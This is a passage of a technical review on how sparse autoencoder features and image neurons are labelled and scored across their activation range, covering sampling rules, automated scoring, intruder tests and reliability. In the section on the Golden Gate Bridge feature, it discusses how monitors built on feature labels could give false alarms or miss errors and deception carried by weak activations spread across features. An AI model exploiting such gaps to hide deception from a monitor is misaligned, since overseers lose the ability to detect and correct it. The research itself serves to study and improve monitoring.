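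These results don't transfer directly to SAE features. A BERT neuron takes some positive or negative value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, and researchers train SAEs partly to avoid mixtures like those in neuron 221. The BERT study shows that top examples can mislead in this way, but we can't infer from it how often they do so for SAE features.

### Features that a program can check

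Bricken and colleagues read SAE features at every level of activation because top examples had made polysemantic neurons look simpler than they were. They extracted 4,096 features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They began with features whose concepts a program can recognise, so they could check far more tokens than a person could read.

Arabic script is easy for a program to identify because its characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. The program scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in text generally. By this test, 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic feature were Arabic. The share was 98% for activations above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active.

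The label "Arabic script" fails for the weakest activations, since only 25% of them are on Arabic text. But that is still about 190 times Arabic's share of the training tokens, which is 0.13%. The weakest activations are a mixture of Arabic and other text, and the share of Arabic grows with activation. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, they found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

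A feature for DNA sequences shows how the checking method can make a feature look less accurate at lower activations. A program checked for strings made of the letters A, T, C and G. Above an activation of 6, all ten randomly chosen examples were DNA, but at lower levels the program often found no DNA where the feature was active. The researchers read examples from several levels and found that the feature was right in all but two of the disagreements. Some of the sequences contained spaces, which the program did not allow for. In another case, the feature fired on the characters that introduce a DNA sequence. Scoring by the program's strict definition would have counted these activations as errors.

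The Hebrew feature seems to have a more genuine problem. At high activations, it responds mainly to Hebrew and to the spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, but at low activations it also responds to other text, especially in languages with their own scripts.

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar check by counting the tokens that activated one feature in each activation range. Most were apostrophes, particularly in the higher ranges. This method works only for features that respond to a few tokens, and it can fail to show that a label is too broad. The label "apostrophes" would fit most of this feature's activations but would also predict many that never occur, because the feature did not fire on every apostrophe. The researchers found two more apostrophe features that responded in other contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't".

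### A human reader and a language model

For most concepts, no simple program can decide whether a label fits. Bricken and colleagues therefore asked one of their own team, Adam Jermyn, to rate features and neurons blind. For each unit, he formed a hypothesis and scored it separately on examples from different activation levels, using the 11 equal-width intervals described earlier. The score, from 0 to 14, combined his confidence in the hypothesis, how consistently the examples matched it, how specific it was, and whether it also matched the output tokens the unit made more likely.

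He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Within features, the higher intervals fitted the overall hypothesis better than the lower ones.

The gap between features and neurons is so large that it probably doesn't depend on the details of the scoring. The median score of 12 is harder to interpret because it is taken over equal-width intervals. A median over individual activations would probably be lower, since most of them are weak. The ratings also come from one person, who covered only two or three intervals per unit on average. The researchers did not think their features were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some polysemanticity might be hidden in the low activations.

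Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, instead of a human reader. They chose four features with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the label cleanly described the text on which the feature fired. A 2 meant the label was loosely related to that text or related to something near it. A 1 meant it was only vaguely relevant, or relevant to a more distant part of the passage, and a 0 meant it was irrelevant to the whole passage. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

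Claude rated the strongest activations of all four features as highly consistent with their labels, and its ratings fell as activation fell. Some weak activations were still recognisably related to the label. The brain-sciences feature also responded to psychology and related philosophy. The transit feature, which fires strongly on trains, tunnels and even wormholes, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

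These features are close to a best case because the researchers picked them for their simple labels. The fit of typical features probably declines at least as much at low activations. Templeton and colleagues also applied the scale to randomly chosen features. Their activations matched their labels better than those of random neurons did, but that comparison doesn't show how quickly a typical feature's fit declines.

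The researchers were not very worried about the decline. They expected the weakest activations to mean little, and they had found that rounding small activations to zero could improve the fit at the low end without making the SAE much worse at reconstructing the model's activity. They also argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model. Reading examples can't test that claim, because it is about what the network does.

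### Why labels fit weak activations less well

Anthropic's two studies suggest several causes for the decline. Some of these would make weak activations noise, while others would make them part of what the feature represents.

An activation might reflect how strongly the text so far suggests the concept. After "We drove across the Golden", the next word is probably "Gate" but could be something else, so a weak activation of the bridge feature would be reasonable. If this is the main cause of weak activations, they should occur mostly on ambiguous text, and adding a few words that resolve the ambiguity should either raise the activation or remove it. A weak activation in a passage that is unambiguously about Alcatraz doesn't fit this account.

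Another possible account is that the feature responds most strongly to central examples of a concept and less strongly to related ones. If so, activation should fall as the subject moves away from the bridge itself, perhaps first to similar bridges and then to other San Francisco landmarks. The weak activations should mostly get a 1 or a 2 on Claude's scale. Many 0s would be evidence against this account, since a 0 means the label is irrelevant even to the surrounding passage.

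The SAE might also have learned a direction that is slightly off. Bricken and colleagues mention this possibility, and a little geometry shows why it would leave the strong activations looking clean. Suppose *u* is the right direction for the bridge and *v* is an unrelated direction at right angles to it. The SAE reads along a direction *w* that is tilted from *u* towards *v* by an angle θ. If the model's activity contains an amount *a* of the bridge and an amount *c* of the other concept, the feature's activation, ignoring its offset, is

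$$w \cdot (a\,u + c\,v) = a\cos\theta + c\sin\theta$$

With a tilt of 10 degrees, a passage with *a* = 10 and none of the other concept gives an activation of 9.8. A passage with *c* = 10 and none of the bridge concept gives 1.7. All the strong activations are then about the bridge. But if the other concept is 50 times as common, about 98% of the activations have nothing to do with the bridge. A label written from top examples would correctly name the intended concept but misdescribe nearly every token on which the feature fires.

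Interference would produce the same numbers even if the SAE learned *u* perfectly. A network that stores more concepts than it has neurons can't keep all their directions at right angles, and another concept whose direction leaned towards *u* to the same degree would still give an activation of 1.7. Unlike an error in *w*, interference is in the model itself, so later layers that read along *u* would also pick up the unwanted 1.7. Training several SAEs on the same model could help separate the two, because errors in the learned direction should vary from one SAE to the next, while overlap between the model's own directions should remain.

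Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of their small model from different random starting weights, trained an SAE on it, and found another Arabic feature. Its activations correlated at 0.91 with the first feature's, but it was more specific to Arabic in the lowest range, between 0 and 1. This suggests that at least some of the first feature's weak activations on other text were accidents of one training run. Since both the model and the SAE changed, the comparison doesn't show which caused them.

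It is also hard to tell whether a feature is responding to a related concept or to interference. Templeton and colleagues found that the directions of features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, are close to that of the bridge feature, and that those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are somewhat further away. A passage about Alcatraz could therefore activate the bridge feature just because the two directions overlap. We might call that interference, or say that the model represents the two landmarks as similar. Which description is better depends on whether the rest of the network uses the overlap.

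Finally, the label may be slightly wrong, as the program's definition of DNA was. To test this, researchers can write a new label after reading the weak examples, then score both labels on fresh text. If the new label fits the weak activations better and causes no extra false alarms on inactive text, the old label was inaccurate. The test has to count false alarms because a label can always be made to fit more examples by making it vaguer.

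Some researchers now give the explainer weaker examples from the start. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which studies models that route each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, uses a labelling prompt with five top-activating passages and five drawn at random from all those that activate the feature. The stated purpose of the random set is to guard against over-fitting to extreme cases. For the invented feature from the previous section, three or four of the five random passages would usually come from the weakest quarter of the activation range. An explainer given both sets can detect that they differ, though it may still base its label on the clearer one.

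A histogram of a feature's activations gives another clue. If the feature combines one clear concept with low-level noise, the histogram may have two peaks with a gap between them, where a researcher could place a cutoff. If activation falls gradually as relatedness or confidence decreases, there may be no gap. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text so that it activates a chosen feature, includes some two-peaked features because earlier work had described them as particularly high-quality. A gap makes the upper peak easier to label, but researchers still have to read examples from the lower peak to find out what is in it.

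With labelled text, researchers can compare activation distributions without reading individual examples. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues collect a unit's activations on text about different known concepts and measure how much the distributions differ. They found less overlap between concepts in SAE features than in the original models' neurons. This method can show whether activation strength separates sports news from business news, for example, but it can't identify concepts that nobody labelled, and the weakest activations may well contain such concepts.

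All these explanations assume that a feature has one correct description, even if noise obscures it. Lewis Smith objects to that assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, arguing that researchers who rank features by how well their activations can be explained presuppose that each feature has a single meaning. One can accept that networks store concepts as directions, and that they store more concepts than they have neurons, without accepting this. If Smith is right, some weak activations may only make sense in combination with whatever else is active at the time, so rewriting the label would not help explain them.

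### The argument over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The ratings of the bridge feature started a useful argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a user called Robert_AIZI praised the work but worried that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". He pointed out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the label is irrelevant to the median passage that activates the bridge feature. He estimated by eye from the published graph that at least 90% of the activations, and possibly 99%, were in the weak group. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases but unhelpful in most others.

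If his reading of the graph is right, the median rating of 0 fits a tilted direction or interference better than it fits weak responses to related landmarks, which should have received at least a 1.

He also objected that Anthropic highlighted the top examples, and that its feature browser showed samples from evenly spaced intervals without showing how many activations each interval contained. Readers could easily think the middle intervals were typical, when one of them might hold 0.4% of the activations. He asked Anthropic to publish the percentage in each interval.

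Whether this matters depends on how the label is used. Robert_AIZI accepted that a label based on top examples is good enough for forcing a feature to ten times its maximum to change the model's behaviour, but it is much less useful for monitoring. He argued that shutting down a system whenever its "code error" feature fired would cause too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would miss some real errors. He gave no count for that feature, and it was not among the four that Claude rated at each level of activation. Still, the general point seems right, because a monitor has to handle every activation, and most are weak.

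Logan Riggs, a past co-author of his, agreed in the comments that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activation alone. But he thought it was also a mistake to count all activations equally, because removing small ones harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. He suggested dividing the sum of the bridge-related activations by the sum of all the feature's activations.

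The two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose that strong activations are ten times as large as weak ones on average, and that all of the strong ones and none of the weak ones are about the bridge. If 10% of activations are strong, they make up about 53% of the total activation, and the label describes roughly half of what the feature does. If only 1% are strong, they make up about 9%. The choice between Robert_AIZI's two readings of the graph therefore hardly affects his own argument, since most activations are weak either way, but it greatly changes the result on Riggs's measure.

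Riggs still thought unexplained weak activations were a problem for the study of circuits, the pathways by which a network computes later features from earlier ones. Suppose a later feature adds the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. When the bridge feature is strongly active, a researcher can explain the result as enthusiasm about the bridge. When both inputs are weakly active, their labels may not fit either one, and then the explanation fails even though the researcher has labelled every part of the circuit.

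He made a similar point about the "code error" feature. If its weak activations serve other purposes, removing the feature would also damage the abilities that depend on them. Errors or deception might also be represented by weak activations spread across several features whose labels don't mention them. A monitor that checked only the feature with the relevant label would miss them.

Riggs acknowledged some evidence against this last possibility. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed the code-error feature on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug, which suggests that one feature carries much of the information about the error. However, they suppressed the feature by setting it to minus five times its maximum. This is a much stronger intervention than switching it off, and it could have overridden weaker signals in other features.

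In response, Robert_AIZI suggested ignoring activations below about half of a feature's maximum, which would exclude the noisy weak ones. This would make the labels more trustworthy, but its value depends on how many tokens have any feature active above that cutoff, a figure he had asked Anthropic to publish. If few do, most tokens would be left without an explanation.

The post also proposed searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature fires on it. This would show how reliably the feature fires when its concept is present, which Anthropic calls the feature's sensitivity. Reading activating examples can't measure sensitivity, even if the examples cover the full range of activations, because they leave out any mentions of the bridge on which the feature doesn't fire. Templeton and colleagues had done a small check of this kind on the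 opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that did not fire on new text written to match their activating examples, even though those examples look coherent and the features' explanations scored over 0.9 in automated tests. Three of these failures may be due to the new text, which began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. The paper also shows the opposite error. Eight features were chosen at random from those that fired reliably on matching text but whose explanations scored 0.6 or lower, and most of them looked interpretable to a human reader.

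### Strong activations that don't fit the label

In all the cases so far, the label fits the strongest activations and fails on weaker ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features whose labels fail on the strongest activations instead. These features activate very strongly on the special token that marks the beginning of a text, sometimes orders of magnitude more strongly than on ordinary words. A feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reached 156 on this token, and one labelled as being about weight loss reached 100.5. When the researchers artificially activated the features, the model's output still changed in line with the labels.

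For these features, the top activation is misleading, and a researcher would learn more from much weaker activations. Equal-width sampling would also fail, because its intervals depend on the largest activation. With a maximum of 156 and 11 intervals, any activation below 14 on an ordinary word would fall into the lowest interval. Removing the marker before setting the intervals would avoid this, but a researcher would have to notice the marker first.

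The same study found a family of features that are active on more than 90% of tokens. The strongest activating examples for such a feature might happen to share a topic, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT did. But a random sample of its activations would look much like a random sample of text.

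## Experiments that compare sampling rules in language models

A label may fit weak activations badly because the feature is noisy at low levels, or because the explainer's examples included no weak activations. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the explainer different examples of the same feature and testing every resulting label on the same passages. Comparing a label with examples by reading them can't do this. Researchers can also keep the label fixed and change the test, or run experiments without a label.

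### Changing what the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which examples to show the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, using more than 500 features from the larger of their Gemma 2 9b SAEs. The explainer wrote labels from the strongest examples, from a random sample of all activating examples, or from a sample spread evenly over the deciles. They scored all the labels on the same balanced test, drawn equally from every decile. The table gives the median scores.

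| Examples the explainer saw | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from the top-activating examples scored lowest on fuzzing and detection, but only by two to four points. Other choices had effects of about the same size. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and using an explainer with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised it from 0.70 to 0.76.

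Labels written from the strongest examples were more accurate on non-activating passages but less accurate on activating passages outside the top of the distribution, and their accuracy fell faster towards the lowest deciles. Half of the test passages were non-activating, so the gain on that half partly offset the loss on the other, which kept the overall gap small.

Labels written from the whole distribution also lost accuracy in the lower deciles, but less than labels written from top examples did. So showing the explainer only top examples causes some of the decline, but not all of it.

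One of the features shows how a label can be too narrow. The explainer described it from the strongest examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From the whole distribution, it described buffers, zones and cushions, along with "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. Someone who saw only the first label would think the feature represents a concept, while the second suggests that it responds at least partly to spelling.

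Another feature shows the opposite failure. The explainer wrote a label from the strongest examples about food and events involving food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Its label from random activating examples said that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles" and similar words. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than a random label.

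The first label's score suggests that the food feature has a clear meaning even at low activations. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, a detection score of 0.89 requires a recall of at least 78%, even if the label produced no false alarms. Because the test drew equally from all ten deciles, many of the weaker passages must have fitted the food label too. The explainer seems to have missed this pattern. One remedy would be to write a label with each sampling rule, keep the one that does better across all deciles, and report its score on fresh passages.

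The order is reversed in the embedding column, where the strongest examples produce the highest-scoring labels. The best rule for choosing the explainer's examples therefore depends partly on the scoring method. Embedding scoring may favour a short label about one topic over a broader one that lists several contexts.

### Changing what the scorer is tested on

A test on only the strongest activating passages would have hidden the losses in the lower deciles, as Paulo and colleagues point out.

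A test that draws its activating passages only from the strongest decile could even pick the wrong label. Suppose that label A, written from top examples, fits 95% of activating passages in the strongest decile and 60% overall, and correctly excludes 98% of non-activating passages. For label B, written from the whole distribution, the corresponding figures are 90%, 75% and 92%. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, A scores higher if the activating passages come only from the strongest decile (96.5% to 91%), but B scores higher if they cover all deciles (83.5% to 79%).

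These numbers are invented, but they show when a reversal can happen. With the weights *w_b* and fitted shares *m_b* from the earlier formula for recall, the difference between two labels is

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_b w_b\,\left(m_b^A - m_b^B\right)$$

Changing the weights on the bands can change whether A or B has higher recall only if A fits better in some bands and B in others. Paulo and colleagues describe this pattern in some of their labels. Labels written from a broader sample covered more varied passages but sometimes fitted the most strongly activating ones less well.

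### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label to learn how much of the decline comes from the features themselves. They showed a reader five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activated the same feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not that one. The reader had to find the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

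The researchers drew all four activating passages from the same activation decile so that they could measure accuracy separately for each decile. They highlighted the active tokens in those passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The features came from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

The researchers did the test themselves on 56 features and found the intruder 65% of the time. In the highest deciles, their accuracy averaged 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Language models also did worse on weak activations, with accuracy up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the lowest. Their accuracy in the lowest decile was still well above chance.

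Accuracy in this test is not the same as the share of passages that fit a pattern. Suppose a share *m* of a decile's passages fit the feature's main pattern, and the rest look unrelated to it and to one another. A careful reader will notice the pattern if at least two of the four passages show it, and will then guess among the passages that don't. The reader's expected accuracy is

$$A = m^4 + 2m^3(1-m) + 2m^2(1-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\left[4m(1-m)^3 + (1-m)^4\right]$$

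If the label fit whole passages at the rates given earlier for the invented feature's four bands, accuracy on the intruder test would be about 25%, 45%, 82% and 96%, from the weakest band to the strongest. In the weakest band, the reader would do little better than chance even though a quarter of the passages fit the label.

For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower deciles. Under the formula's assumptions, that would require about 86% of the weak passages to fit the main pattern. By contrast, the bridge feature's label was irrelevant to most of its weak activations. The most interpretable features were chosen because they scored well, so they don't show what is typical.

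High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a feature has only one meaning. If a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, a reader who recognises both can be fooled only when three of the four passages share one concept and the fourth has the other. That happens half the time, and the reader then guesses between the two odd passages and is right half the time, so accuracy would be 75%. A label naming just one of the concepts would have a recall of 50%.

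The highlighting may also have made the test easier. Many features activate on several neighbouring tokens, while randomly chosen tokens are usually scattered through the passage. A reader could sometimes spot the intruder from how its highlights are spaced, without understanding what the other passages have in common.

Language models can replace human readers fairly well here. Across the 56 features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of the human readers, though it was usually lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, two humans' accuracies correlated at 0.87. The small model Llama 3.1 8b was a poor substitute, with an accuracy of 27% and a correlation of 0.64 with the humans. These correlations use each feature's average accuracy over all deciles, so they don't show that humans and models agree equally well about weak activations.

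Since the test uses no label, a bad label can't explain why accuracy falls. Weakly activating passages must share less that a reader can recognise from 32 tokens. They may be noisier, or they may share something that is subtle or depends on earlier text.

Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile. If a feature only detected whether one concept was present, strong and weak passages should look alike, and accuracy should be near 20%. If activation measured the degree of something, a strong passage among weak ones should be about as easy to find as a weak passage among strong ones.

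The results fitted neither account. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70b found the one passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest. When one strong passage was placed among four weak ones, the model's accuracy was only about 13%, worse than guessing. A likely reason is that weak passages resemble one another less than strong ones do. The strong passage may then look like the clearest example of what the group shares, which would lead the model to pick one of the others.

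### Chance in the choice of examples

The average score over hundreds of features can be reliable even if individual scores are not. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring process while changing one part at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and tried four text collections, five random draws of examples, two explainers, and three rewordings of each label.

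Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and *σ²_within* is the variance in a single feature's score when the process changes. A value of 1 means each feature's score stays the same when the process changes, and a value near 0 means the scores give almost no information about which features are easier to explain. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

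| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label had little effect on these two scores, but drawing new examples removed nearly all of the consistent differences between features. About nine of the ten features with the best detection scores stayed in the top ten when the labels were reworded. The top-ten lists from two different draws shared less than one feature on average.

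Part of this instability seems to be an artifact of the experiment. Over the five draws, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If each feature had received its own independent draw, averages over this many features should have moved by only about 0.02. They moved much more than that, and in nearly the same way for two unrelated models. Each draw probably shared something across all features, such as the ranks of the chosen examples.

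A shift that affects every feature lowers the ICC without changing which features score best. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing this shift would raise the ICC for Pythia's simulation scores from −0.02 to about 0.12. That is still very poor, so the shift alone doesn't explain the main result.

Scores are also less precise when fewer passages are tested. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature. If a label's true accuracy is 74%, a score from 20 passages has a standard error of about ten percentage points, compared with about three for the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used.

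Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including rewording, where its ICC was 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus. However, its average scores in this study were 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing, while Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. A test that hardly works for any feature can't rank features consistently, so the low reliability may be due more to this study's version of fuzzing than to the method in general.

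van der Ben and colleagues also compared these sources of variation with the effect of the SAE's design. For Pythia's simulation scores, an appendix attributes 50% of the variance to the draw, 38% to the text collection and 2% to the design. The main text gives 59% for the draw and less than 7% for the design, but the order is the same. The appendix percentages add up to about 100 without including differences between features, so only the ICC shows how the noise compares with those differences.

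Some of the variation between text collections may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves. A feature for programming terms, for example, should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, and a good scoring method would detect that. This doesn't explain variation between two samples from the same collection.

None of this compares top examples with the whole distribution, because every draw took ten sequences from a feature's 100 strongest. The distinction can also disappear in a small body of text, where a feature may activate on very few sequences. The study used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each collection. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired on the main collection, only 143 had at least ten activating sequences. For the other 115, the "top ten" included every activating sequence, however weak.

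### What researchers did in 2026

Studies from 2026 still differ widely in how they choose examples. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced an SAE that selects, for each token, the layer that matters most for the model's next prediction. To compare it with other designs, they kept features with activations above 15 and at least four active contexts. GPT-4o then scored 100 random features per design from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were.

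ScopeSAE had 5,319 features that passed the filter, compared with 2,916 for TopK, a standard design. Its average rating was 4.44, compared with 4.15 for TopK. These results favour ScopeSAE, but the count depends on strong activations, and the consistency rating doesn't test whether a label can predict when the feature fires.

A fixed cutoff can also be stricter for some designs than for others if their activations have different scales. Scales do differ between models. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active above 0.1 in Pythia but only above 100 in Apertus. Zeng and colleagues normalised the inputs for all their designs, which should reduce the problem, but an activation of 15 may still not be equivalent across designs.

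Delisle and Tan used the more demanding test described earlier, with hard negatives. They also wrote the labels from one set of articles and tested them on another, so a label couldn't score well just by describing the articles it came from.

| Study | Examples for writing the label | Activating examples in the test | Inactive examples in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Top, random or spread over deciles | Ten from each decile | Random |
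| Paulo and Belrose | No label | Four from one decile | One that activates other features |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Top ten, or ten of the top 100 | Top ten for detection | Random |
| Delisle and Tan | Activating passages from separate articles | All four quarters | Random, and similar text |

### Levels and rankings

Comparisons within a study would still hold if a sampling rule shifted every score by the same amount. Some do hold when the method changes. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained after removing the single direction that dominates a model's activity. For the most important features in Pythia-1.4B, removing it raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.73 when one language model wrote the labels and another scored them, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles. The gain more than halved, but the direction of the change stayed the same, as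 it did in four other models.

Other rankings are less stable. Hard negatives erased Gemma 2 9B's lead over GPT-2, as described earlier. The scoring method can also reverse the order of SAE designs. Of the three designs that van der Ben and colleagues tested on Pythia, Matryoshka had the highest average detection score (0.68) but the lowest average simulation score (0.60). On Apertus, BatchTopK had the highest detection score and the lowest simulation score.

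Sampling rules are more likely to distort comparisons between papers, because each paper may use its own rule. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for their SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. But the larger SAE also scored 0.73 when its labels were written from top examples. If one group had labelled the larger SAE from top examples and another had labelled the smaller one from the whole distribution, the two SAEs would have had the same median score.

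None of these experiments scores the same SAEs on both top examples and the whole distribution, so they don't show how often switching between the two would by itself change the SAEs' ranking. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the larger SAE's features beat the model's neurons by 0.76 to 0.62 on fuzzing, even when only the 32 most active neurons on each token counted. That gap is more than three times the effect of changing the explainer's examples, but a lead of two or three points between SAE designs is small enough for the sampling rule to matter.

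## Studies with human raters and labelled data

In most of the experiments described so far, a language model judged whether a label fitted a passage. If that model misunderstands a concept in the same way as the explainer, a bad label can score well. Human raters and labelled datasets provide a separate check. Most studies that use them deal with image networks, because people can quickly tell whether a photograph contains a dog and large collections of labelled photographs already exist.

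The units in these image studies are ordinary neurons rather than SAE features. In many image networks, a neuron produces a grid with one activation per region of the image. Researchers either compare the grid with the objects in the image or average it to get one number per image.

### A separate explanation for each band

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses images with concept labels on every pixel. It keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations and picks the concept whose pixels overlap most with them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula such as "cat OR dog". The formulas showed that some neurons detect several unrelated things, but the method still used only the highest activations.

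La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the whole range. A clustering algorithm sorts a neuron's non-zero activations into five groups of similar strength, and the smallest and largest values in each group become the limits of a band. The bands are therefore neither equal-width nor equal-count. A search then finds the formula *L* that best matches each band *b*, using the score

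$$\text{IoU}(L, b) = \frac{|M_b \cap S_L|}{|M_b \cup S_L|}$$

Here *M_b* is the set of pixels, over all images, where the neuron's activation lies in the band, and *S_L* is the set of pixels that fit the formula. The score is their overlap divided by their combined area.

The explanations change from band to band. La Rosa and colleagues found two patterns, which they call "unspecialized activations", where a neuron responds to nothing in particular, and "progressive specialization", where its response narrows towards specific concepts as activation rises. They also found that moving the cutoff for "highest activations" favours some kinds of label over others. A network could therefore look uninterpretable at the top of the range and still be interpretable lower down, or the reverse.

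A neuron's label can change from one band to the next even when the neuron is responding to the same thing. The score also counts the concept's pixels outside the band, which lowers the score of a label that fits every band. Suppose a neuron fires on all 1,000 dog pixels in a dataset and on nothing else, with 200 of them in each band. The label "dog" fits every activation in the lowest band but scores only 200/1,000, or 0.20. Suppose also that 100 of the dog pixels belong to poodles and 60 of those are in the lowest band. "Poodle" fits only 30% of the band, but it scores 60/240, or 0.25, so it becomes the band's label.

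La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several other measures alongside this score. One of them, activation coverage, would expose the mistake. It is the share of a band's activations that the label fits, which is *m_b* in the earlier formula for recall. In this example it is 100% for "dog" and 30% for "poodle".

### Neurons as weighted sums of concepts

Five formulas of three concepts each make a long explanation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tried to cover the whole range with a shorter one. They predict a neuron's activation on an image *x* as

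$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where *P(cᵢ | x)* is the probability that the image contains concept *cᵢ*, and *wᵢ* is that concept's weight. An explanation might read "3 × snow + 1 × dog". The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a piece of text matches an image. With SigLIP, the list of possible concepts includes about 6,800 English nouns. The method fits the weights to 70% of the images, using activations of every strength, and keeps adding concepts, up to ten, for as long as each one improves the prediction enough.

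Neuron 136 in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the most strongly activating images identify the snow but miss the dogs, while the linear explanation includes both. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

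The weights alone don't show at which activation levels a concept appears. A neuron that fires at 1 on every picture of a dog will have a fitted weight of about 1 for "dog". So will a neuron that fires at 3 on a third of dog pictures and at 0 on the rest, because the average is the same. Oikarinen and Weng also split the activation range into eight equal-width bands and plot which classes appear in each, which would distinguish the two cases.

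Each explanation was scored by the correlation between the activations simulated from it on new images and the neuron's true activations. For ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled photographs, the test used 10,000 images and gave strong activations no extra weight. The other methods in the table rely on strong activations. MILAN describes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and CLIP-Dissect matches concepts to the top 100. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 are transformers, a newer design than ResNet.

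| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear (existing labels) | Linear (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The linear explanations score highest in every comparison, but part of their lead comes from their length. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version uses 4.7 concepts per neuron on average, while the other methods use one. When Oikarinen and colleagues later limited every method to a single concept, the linear method scored 0.24 on ResNet-50 against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, losing roughly three-quarters of its lead. On ViT-B/16, where its explanations were already short, it scored 0.30 against 0.18 and kept more than half of its lead.

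A method's score also depends on its list of concepts. When limited to one concept per neuron, chosen from the existing labels, the linear method scored 0.18 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect. In the same later comparison, the five-band method of La Rosa and colleagues scored only 0.15 despite using 15 concepts per neuron, probably in part because its list lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet classifiers learn to tell apart. A low score for a method with a fixed list may therefore be due to missing concepts rather than a badly chosen range of activations.

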